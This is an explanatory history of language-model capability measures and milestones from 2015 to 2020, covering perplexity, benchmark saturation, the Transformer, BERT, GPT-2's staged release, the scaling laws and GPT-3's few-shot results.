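# The pace of AI capability gains, from barely coherent text to autonomous cybercrime

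## The claim, and how AI capability is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s has come largely through language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can then produce prose, computer code or commands. Early models became incoherent within a sentence or two, while recent ones pass professional examinations, write working software and carry out many of the steps of a computer intrusion. Researchers, companies and governments base much of what they expect of the next few years on how quickly this happened.

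Nicholas Carlini, a computer security and machine learning researcher, makes a typical version of the claim in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. He published the essay in March 2025, a week before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that in five years language models had gone from programs that could "barely string together a coherent paragraph" to ones that solve mathematics problems at the level of early doctoral students and write code at the level of expert competitive programmers.

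Carlini drew two opposite futures from this. In one, growth continues, and within three to five years the models outdo human experts at most economically useful mental work. He compared this to chip-making, where each generation of machines made the next one possible, and he saw a hint of the same thing in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers had an existing model attempt hard problems, then trained it to favour the attempts that were correct. In the other future, growth continues for a year or two and then stops, because training data, computing power or money runs out, or because the design of the models has some hard limit. He compared this to the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. An observer at that point could reasonably have expected people to reach Mars, but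 the share then fell by half and never recovered. He argued that language models have also advanced by brute force, with the cost of the most expensive training run rising from a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to a few tens of millions five years later. He thought neither extreme likely and expected something in between. He also acknowledged that until about 2021 he had regarded these models as toys.

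The claim raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is what rose, which depends on which tests one trusts. The second is how fast it rose, which requires dates and a unit of measurement. The third is what follows for the future, which is harder to answer. Carlini derived both a boom and a plateau from the same five years, so one cannot tell from the past rate alone which to expect.

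The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes progress over three years rather than five. When the chatbot ChatGPT launched, leading systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write functional software from simple instructions or match specialists on doctoral-level science questions, and now they can. When the five-year period starts depends on whether "barely coherent" refers to a sentence, a paragraph or a page. When it ends depends on whether the milestone is solving a competition problem or carrying out a computer intrusion without a person directing each step.

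### What a language model does

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. To write, the program picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces everything this way, from sonnets to database queries.

The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which are set during training. The training software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, and it is the usual measure of how much effort went into a model. This measure has become less complete because, according to the *International AI Safety Report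 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from further training after this first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, when the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

A user can get a model trained only to predict the next word to translate or do arithmetic by writing input that the desired answer would naturally follow. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model a few worked examples, such as three English words each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word on its own. The most likely next word is the French equivalent of the fourth. The examples affect the output only as part of the input text, and the model's weights do not change.

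An agent is a language model given tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model then predicts another command based on that result. This lets a program that only outputs text edit files, browse the web or probe a network. Measurements of agents also have to account for errors late in a task, since an agent can go wrong at the fortieth step after thirty-nine good ones.

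### Perplexity

Perplexity, the oldest of the common measures, is closely tied to what a language model is trained to do. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next word of a text it has not seen before, and lower is better. A model that always divides its probability equally among 20 words, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 20. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describe the extreme case of a model that gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability, so that its perplexity equals the size of the vocabulary. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

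Real models spread their probability unevenly, so the general definition takes an average. For a text of N words to which the model assigns the probability P,

perplexity = P^(−1/N).

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates perplexity with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. It gives the text "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.041. Its perplexity on that text is the fifth root of the inverse, which is 1.89. There are still three possible words at each point, but the second model's perplexity is lower because it gives most of the words in this text a higher probability.

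The same chapter compares three very simple models on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The first uses only how common each word is and has a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word as well lowers the perplexity to 170, and using the previous two words lowers it to 109.

Perplexity changes smoothly and can be computed without a grader, but it has two drawbacks as a measure of the pace of AI progress. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models use the same vocabulary, and developers often change vocabularies. More seriously, perplexity measures prediction, and a model that predicts better need not be better at any given task. For example, a fall in perplexity from 20 to 15 does not show whether the model can now repair a program. *N-gram Language Models* recommends confirming any improvement in perplexity on a real task.

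### Why percentage scores make poor speedometers

Researchers measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. The result is usually a percentage. Models that are too weak for a benchmark all score close to zero, and models that are too strong all score close to 100%, so the score is a useful measure of a model's capability only between those extremes.

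*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives examples of one benchmark that is too hard to distinguish between two models and another that is too easy. OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, so their scores would not show the difference between them.

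Their formula for this has three ingredients, the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope, α, reflects how widely the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability raises the score from near 0% to near 100%.

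The curve can mislead even when progress is steady. If capability rises by the same amount each year, so that α(C − D) takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who follows only the scores will see a slow start, two years of rapid gains, and then a plateau.

For the same reason a percentage point is worth more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Compare a move from 50% to 55% with a move from 90% to 95%. Both are five points. The first cuts the errors from 50 in a hundred to 45, a reduction of one tenth, and the second cuts them from 10 to 5, which is half. The odds of a right answer, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, show the same contrast:

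| Move | Errors per 100 questions | Odds of a right answer | Odds multiply by | Change in α(C − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 50 to 45 | 1 to 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 10 to 5 | 9 to 19 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 2 to 1 | 49 to 99 | 2.02 | 0.70 |

The last column follows from the formula because α(C − D) is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the formula holds, then compared with the step from 50% to 55%, the step from 90% to 95% takes nearly four times the gain in capability, and the step from 98% to 99% takes more than three times the gain.

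This correction has limits too, because the effective range of a real benchmark is seldom 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in the questions or the answer key can keep the best attainable score below 100%. If five in a hundred questions are faulty, a flawless model might score only 95%, and odds computed from that raw score would make its perfect performance look mediocre. Also, when almost every model scores near zero, the data hardly show how far the models are from succeeding, which is why Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

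Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are near the highest level any model has reached, which can be well short of 100%. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the gap that chance alone might produce. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks under two years old, 43% had already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

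The count of 29 deserves some caution because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate chance error. To keep the largest tests from dominating, they calculate it as though a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the first model scores 90% and the fifth 85% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, their rule treats it as a test of about 32 questions and puts the index at 0.70, on the border of "high" saturation. With all 1,000 questions counted, the index is practically zero, and the two models' performance is plainly different. When the researchers switched to the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category, though the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same. It is therefore safer to say that many benchmarks saturate quickly than that half of them have.

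When models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and its scores do not continue the old trend. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, gives the example of a person looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013. That person might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen from them that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. High scores can also overstate usefulness. By 2018, the essay points out, language models had passed human performance on one reading-comprehension benchmark and were still useless for most tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general difference between test results and practical value the "evaluation gap".

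### From doubling times to yearly growth

Measuring a long rise in AI capability requires a scale without a maximum score that models can reach. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into a single score.

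Task length has a true zero, so it can double, and its growth can be measured as a doubling time. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their combined score at the difficulty of WinoGrande for convenience, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on that scale and growth is measured in points per year. They found that the leading models' scores rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 points a year. When they matched scores to time horizons, a gain of 0.55 points corresponded to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, so whether progress is called "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on the scale used.

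For quantities that can double, the conversion is short. Over a period of t days, something with a doubling time of T days doubles t/T times. For one year this gives

yearly factor = 2^(365/T).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, gives 365/207, or about 1.76, doublings a year, so the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4, each year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 12/3.6, or about 3.33, doublings a year and a yearly factor of about 10.

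Halving the doubling time does far more than double the growth, because the yearly factors multiply. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 207 days grows to about 450 times its original size, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows to about 100,000 times.

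## 2015 to 2018: text that lost its thread, and the turn to pre-training

In 2015 the usual program for generating text was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running record of what it has read. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), a blog post by Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at Stanford University, showed what these networks could do and included code that anyone could run. His networks predicted single characters rather than words. Each learned from a single text file and started with no information about spelling, punctuation or what a word is.

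Karpathy trained one network on about a million characters of essays by the investor Paul Graham. It produced passages such as "If you have a different physical investment are become in people who reduced". Every word is spelled correctly and most neighbouring pairs are plausible, but together the words do not form a sentence. When he set the network to pick the most likely character nearly every time, it repeated one phrase about startups endlessly.

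Generated text in stricter formats had the same fault over longer stretches. A network trained on Wikipedia closed its brackets correctly but invented web addresses. Another, trained on a mathematics textbook, opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. A third, trained on 474 megabytes of source code for the Linux operating system, made very few syntax errors but used variables it had never declared.

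### Why the form held and the meaning drifted

A recurrent network carries everything it has read in one list of numbers, its hidden state. At each character it computes a new state from the old state and the character it has just read:

h_t = tanh(W_hh h_(t−1) + W_xh x_t).

Here x_t is the current character in numerical form, h_(t−1) is the previous state, and W_hh and W_xh are weights learned in training. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network predicts the next character from h_t alone, and h_t is the same length after ten characters as after ten thousand. Karpathy actually used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a variant whose more elaborate update preserves information for longer, but its state also has a fixed size.

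The network can learn to spell despite this bottleneck because spelling depends mostly on the last few characters, and every word in the training text provides more practice. The theme of a paragraph is harder to keep track of because it affects each prediction only slightly, and the network has to retain it through hundreds of updates. Karpathy saw spelling emerge before longer-range structure when he sampled from a network at intervals during its training on *War and Peace*. The network first produced jumbled letters separated by spaces, then short words such as "we" and "his", then longer words and names. Connections across several words came much later.

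His training method was a further limit. For the Graham essays, it traced each error back through at most 100 characters, less than two lines of print, so it did not directly train the network to keep information for longer. Some information still lasted longer. For example, Karpathy found individual numbers in the state that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks. A larger state can hold more, but doubling its size quadruples the arithmetic at every step. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, by Karpathy, Johnson and Li, described the limitations of LSTMs that same year as still "rather poorly understood".

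### The One Billion Word benchmark

Researchers tracked these models' progress mainly by perplexity. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) provided a common test with almost a billion words of training text. Its baseline, a model based on counts of sequences of up to five words, had a perplexity of 67.6.

*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered the best result for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. This meant that the typical probability the best model gave to the correct word rose from about 1.9% to 3.3%. The new LSTM had about one billion parameters (another name for weights), compared with 20 billion in the previous record holder. The record for averaging the predictions of many models fell from 41.0 to 23.7. The best results took three weeks on 32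 graphics processors (GPUs), and the best models were the largest that would fit in a GPU's memory.

The combined models could usually finish a sentence. Jozefowicz and colleagues judged their samples high quality, with occasional mistakes. One sample has 800 people gathering at "Hever Castle on Long Beach", which puts an English castle on an American shore, and then compares their number to a funeral procession. Models like these were the state of the art in 2016, when a survey asked AI researchers when machines would match people at various tasks. If the rise described as happening "in five years" starts from text that breaks down within a sentence, it starts around 2015, ten years before Carlini's essay.

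The record did not lead to coherent paragraphs, and the benchmark could not measure coherence between sentences because its sentences are in random order. It has roughly 0.8 billion words in about 30 million sentences, so each stretch of connected text averages only 27 words. Even within a sentence, distant words helped little with prediction. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) found that an LSTM restricted to sequences of about 13 words came close to the perplexity of an unrestricted one. Lower perplexity was still useful because, as Jozefowicz and colleagues note, better language models often, though not always, improve speech recognition and translation.

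### What the Transformer changed

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running state. Their design, the Transformer, relies on attention, a calculation that directly combines information from different positions in a text. Earlier translation systems had added attention to recurrent networks, and the Transformer kept the attention without the recurrent network.

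Take the words "The dogs behind the old fence", after which a model should make "bark" more likely than "barks". In a recurrent network the information that "dogs" is plural has to pass through four more updates, one for each word that follows it. In a Transformer the calculation at "fence" uses "dogs" directly:

1. For each word the model computes three lists of numbers, which Vaswani and colleagues call a query, a key and a value.
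2. It multiplies the query for "fence" with the key of each word, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per word. A high score marks a word as relevant at this point.
3. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If "dogs" scores 3 and the other five words score 0, "dogs" gets a share of about 80% and each of the others about 4%.
4. It adds up the values of all the words in these proportions and passes the result on to the next stage.

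In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked in Q, K and V,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

The softmax function performs the third step. d_k is how many numbers a key contains, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The model runs several of these calculations in parallel, eight in the original design, and stacks them in layers. Since a weighted sum ignores order, the model also adds a numerical code for position to each word. The number of steps between "dogs" and the prediction would be the same if "dogs" were 400 words back instead of four.

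The design also made training faster. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network computes each state from the one before it, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence however many processors are available. A Transformer doesn't have this dependency, and the whole passage is already known during training, so the model can predict every next word at once, while a mask blocks each position from using the words after it. It still has to generate new text one word at a time.

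Attention compares every pair of positions, so a passage twice as long takes four times as much computation. This hardly mattered for single sentences. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that an attention layer needs less arithmetic than a recurrent one when the text has fewer words than the number of values used to represent each word, which was 512 in their standard model.

"Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer on translation using BLEU, a score for how closely the wording matches that of human translators. The Transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, while the previous best result, from several models combined, was 26.4. Training took 3.5 days on eight GPUs and used less than a third of the computation needed for the earlier combination. A smaller version scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training, with about one twenty-third of the earlier combination's computation. Researchers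 could therefore get better results from the same hardware, and they could also use far more hardware to train a single model.

### Pre-training on raw text

Most language software of the time learned each task from labelled examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. People had to write these examples, so they were scarce. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, contrasts this scarcity with the abundance of raw text. A model can learn to predict the next word without labels, because the text contains the right answer. In pre-training, a model learns from raw text in this way. Developers then adapt it to a task with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

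ELMo, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence introduced in February 2018, still used recurrent networks, one reading each sentence forwards and another backwards. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained these networks on the One Billion Word text, froze their weights, and fed their internal states into existing systems for six tasks. Error rates fell by 6% to 25%, and all six systems set new records. Yet ELMo's networks were a scaled-down version of the record-setting LSTM from 2016 and were worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 39.7 against 30.0. The gains therefore came from putting a language model to a new use.

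OpenAI's GPT followed in June 2018, a Transformer with 117 million parameters that predicted text from left to right. OpenAI then fine-tuned it, which meant training all its weights further on labelled examples instead of freezing them. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, had versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word fragments in a text and trained the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. They trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and stressed that the text had to come as whole documents, not as shuffled sentences like those of the One Billion Word benchmark. Fine-tuning the model for any of their tasks took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

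The main yardstick for these models was GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included tasks with little training data to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another. GPT scored 72.8 overall and BERT 80.5. On the eight tasks that Devlin and colleagues compare, GPT averaged 75.1, against 74.0 for the best earlier systems, but it scored lower than those systems on four of the tasks. BERT's smaller version, about the same size as GPT, averaged 79.6.

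Part of BERT's advantage came from reading in both directions. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on the same text, and it scored 77.8 on a question-answering test, while a comparable two-way model scored 87.9. Enlarging the model from 3 layers to 24 also improved its perplexity and raised its accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 79.8% to 87.8%, even though that task had only 3,600 labelled examples.

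By 2018, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), most leading language systems had begun to use Transformers, and pre-training followed by fine-tuning had become the dominant practice.

### Above the human score, and still of little use

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), published in 2016, tests whether a system can answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. In November 2017 the best result, from a combination of 11 models with ELMo, was 87.4, below the human score of 91.2. By December 2018, about two years after SQuAD was published, a rival system had scored 91.7 and BERT had scored 93.2, both above the human score.

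| Test | Best earlier system | BERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG (accuracy, %) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 for an expert, 88.0 for five annotators |

In the first version of SQuAD, the passage always contains the answer. BERT only had to mark where the answer began and ended, and could not word it differently from the passage. The second version changed only one thing, adding questions that the passage does not answer, and BERT went from two points above the human score to more than six below it. On SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, BERT's lead over the human expert means little because the human scores are based on only 100 questions.

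Scores on GLUE rose just as fast. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) records a score of 88.5 in July 2019 for RoBERTa, a Meta model that used BERT's method with more data and longer training. In 13 months, the leading models had closed more than half of the gap between GPT's score and 100. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE and SQuAD both saturated within about two years of their introduction.

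These scores overstated what a user could do with the models. Each of BERT's results came from a separate copy fine-tuned for one task, and the copy that answered SQuAD questions could not judge paraphrases. Anyone with a new task had to collect labelled examples and train another copy, because there was no way to tell the model what to do. BERT was also poorly suited to writing, because it had learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, and the words to the right don't exist yet when text is being written. Kaliaperumal writes that BERT "could not write a coherent paragraph". GPT's left-to-right design did worse on the 2018 tests but could continue a text, and OpenAI kept it for GPT-2.

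## 2019 and 2020: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had the same basic design as the GPT of 2018, but it was more than ten times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, and learned from more than ten times as much text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) wanted pages that people had found worth reading, so they collected only web pages whose links on the forum site Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. This gave them 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. The model could take in 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, or roughly 700 words of English.

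### Tests without task training

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning without the fine-tuning used for BERT and the first GPT. They reasoned that ordinary web text contains many tasks along with their answers. For instance, people who quote a French phrase often translate it right after, so a model has to learn some translation to predict such pages well. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, because a summary usually follows that abbreviation on the web.

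GPT-2 did best on the tests closest to plain prediction. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, which a person can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. People score above 95%, earlier language models got 19%, and GPT-2 got 52.7%. Most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. When Radford and colleagues filtered out common words of that kind, the score rose to 63.2%, four points above the previous record.

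The other results were weaker:

- **Reading comprehension.** On CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but people score 89. Some of its answers came from crude shortcuts, such as replying to any "who" question with a name from the passage.
- **Summarisation.** Its summaries averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2 also muddled details, such as how many cars had crashed.
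- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% of them correctly, against 30% to 50% for systems that could look things up.

Radford and colleagues called this performance "still far from use-able" in practice, but it was interesting because it improved with model size. They had trained four models on the same text, the smallest as large as the 2018 GPT. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 46.0% to 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2% as the models grew. GPT-2 had not yet learned everything it could from its training text, so there was reason to expect that a larger model or longer training would do better.

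On the One Billion Word benchmark, however, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 42.2, worse than the 2016 LSTM's 30.0. GPT-2 had not been trained on the benchmark's text, and its long context window didn't help because the benchmark's sentences are shuffled.

### Whether GPT-2 was "near-incoherent"

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model did worse on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI listed failures including repetition, sudden changes of topic and errors about how the world works, such as fires burning under water. It acknowledged that it had picked the announcement's samples by hand.

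The research paper also includes samples that nobody hand-picked. In one, GPT-2 continues a history of American soldiers by introducing a Captain Dall, who "was born in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution" and joined the army in 1836. The sentence is grammatical and fits the passage, but the Revolution ended long before 1829, and Dall would have been about seven when he enlisted.

"Near-incoherent" is therefore too harsh a description of GPT-2's sentences and many of its paragraphs, though it is fair for the facts in them. Carlini's description of models that could barely write a coherent paragraph is more accurate, since about half of all attempts failed even on familiar subjects. Five years before his March 2025 essay, GPT-2 was a year old and GPT-3 was two months away, so a comparison starting in the summer of 2020 would begin with a much stronger model. GPT-2 could do almost no useful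 work at either date; researchers later estimated its time horizon at about two seconds.

### The staged release

OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It acknowledged that others could reproduce the work, and presented the delay as an experiment that would give researchers and governments time to prepare. In May 2019 it released the 345-million-parameter version, partly because many others could already train a similar model.

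Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and an outside group published its own replication in August. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak evidence about whether the original worry was reasonable, because nine months is a short time and a model that needed several tries to produce a usable page was of limited value to a spammer. People were already worried about misuse when the model could barely summarise a news story.

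### The scaling laws

The improvement from one GPT-2 size to the next suggested a regular pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained many Transformers, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 3.0 means a perplexity of about 20.

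When model size and data were not holding the result back, the loss L depended on the training compute C through a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050.

C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. It drops out when comparing two training runs, because multiplying the compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−0.050):

| Training compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Reduction in loss | Perplexity, starting from 20 |
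|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 29% | 8.4 |
| about 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 50% | 4.5 |

The law is encouragingly regular, holding over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last. Similar formulas held for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and the amount of data, with 0.095. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

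The design of the network mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. A laboratory could therefore improve its models predictably by spending more, without waiting for a new idea. The formulas implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this led to very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that the formulas called for too little data.

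Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend could not go on for ever. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so the loss has a floor above zero. They also found a contradiction between their formulas. Under the compute law, training data grows slowly as compute increases, but the data law limits how low the loss can go with that much data. The two curves cross at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so the compute law has to fail there or earlier. GPT-3 came close to that point a few months later, with about 3 × 10²³ operations by their rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

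### What a falling loss leaves out

The law predicts an average over every token in a large body of text, so, like perplexity, it doesn't measure particular skills. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(99)/100,000, or about 0.00005, which is far too small to see on a chart when the loss is 2.

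Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it. They wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and GPT-3 was the first large test of this.

### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and trained the model on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. To isolate the effect of size, they also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The loss kept following the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at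 most a slight departure.

They tested each model in three ways. In the zero-shot test, the input contained only an instruction or a question. In the one-shot test, it also contained one worked example, and in the few-shot test, it contained as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. For most tasks, they drew these examples at random from the task's training set.

LAMBADA shows why examples help. GPT-2 had often failed because nothing in its input indicated that the missing word ended the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved examples before each question. GPT-3 could infer from these that the answer was exactly one word, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so the ability to use them came with size.

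| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best other system listed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA, reading comprehension (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions, factual (% correct) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

GPT-2 also had sample pairs in its input for the last two tests, so the fairest comparison for those is with GPT-3's few-shot scores. Size does not explain the whole gain in translation, because OpenAI had removed most non-English text from GPT-2's training data and left it in for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also doubted that 35.0 was the best French-to-English result at the time.

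### Arithmetic by number of digits

Nobody had trained GPT-3 to do sums. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems of each kind in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted an answer as right only if every digit was correct. These are the few-shot results:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
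| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

Memorized answers do not explain GPT-3's arithmetic scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, since it often failed to carry a 1. But its accuracy on addition fell from 80% with three-digit numbers to 26% with four-digit numbers, so whatever method it had learned was incomplete.

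The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time and every other kind less than 10% of the time. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect the result at 175 billion. Part of this jump comes from the strict scoring, which can make steady improvement on individual digits look like sudden improvement on whole answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 12.5% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 86%.

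### Telling its news articles from human ones

Brown and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from newser.com, none of which were in the training data, and had each model write an article of about 200 words for each title. The input included three earlier news articles to set the style. A program chose the outputs so that no one could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the United States then read a mixture of human and generated articles and rated each on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Brown and colleagues left out the "I don't know" answers and counted how many of the rest were correct.

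Readers asked to tell GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, which the researchers included to check that people were paying attention. A second experiment with articles of about 500 words, based on 12 Reuters stories, also gave 52%.

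The experiment shows that readers could not tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones by their style, but it doesn't show that the articles were good journalism. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and made up the details, and the readers were members of the general public, not editors checking facts. Smaller models also did fairly well. Readers identified articles by the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was slightly smaller than GPT-2, only 62% of the time. Given GPT-3's training data and some sample articles, a model of GPT-2's size could therefore bring readers' accuracy most of the way down from its level for the deliberately bad model to chance. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-2 was close to incoherent.

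### Documented weaknesses

Brown and colleagues reported many failures. In longer texts, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and eventually became incoherent. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, whatever wording the researchers tried. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 69.8, well below the 83.1 that BERT had reached in 2018 with fine-tuning.

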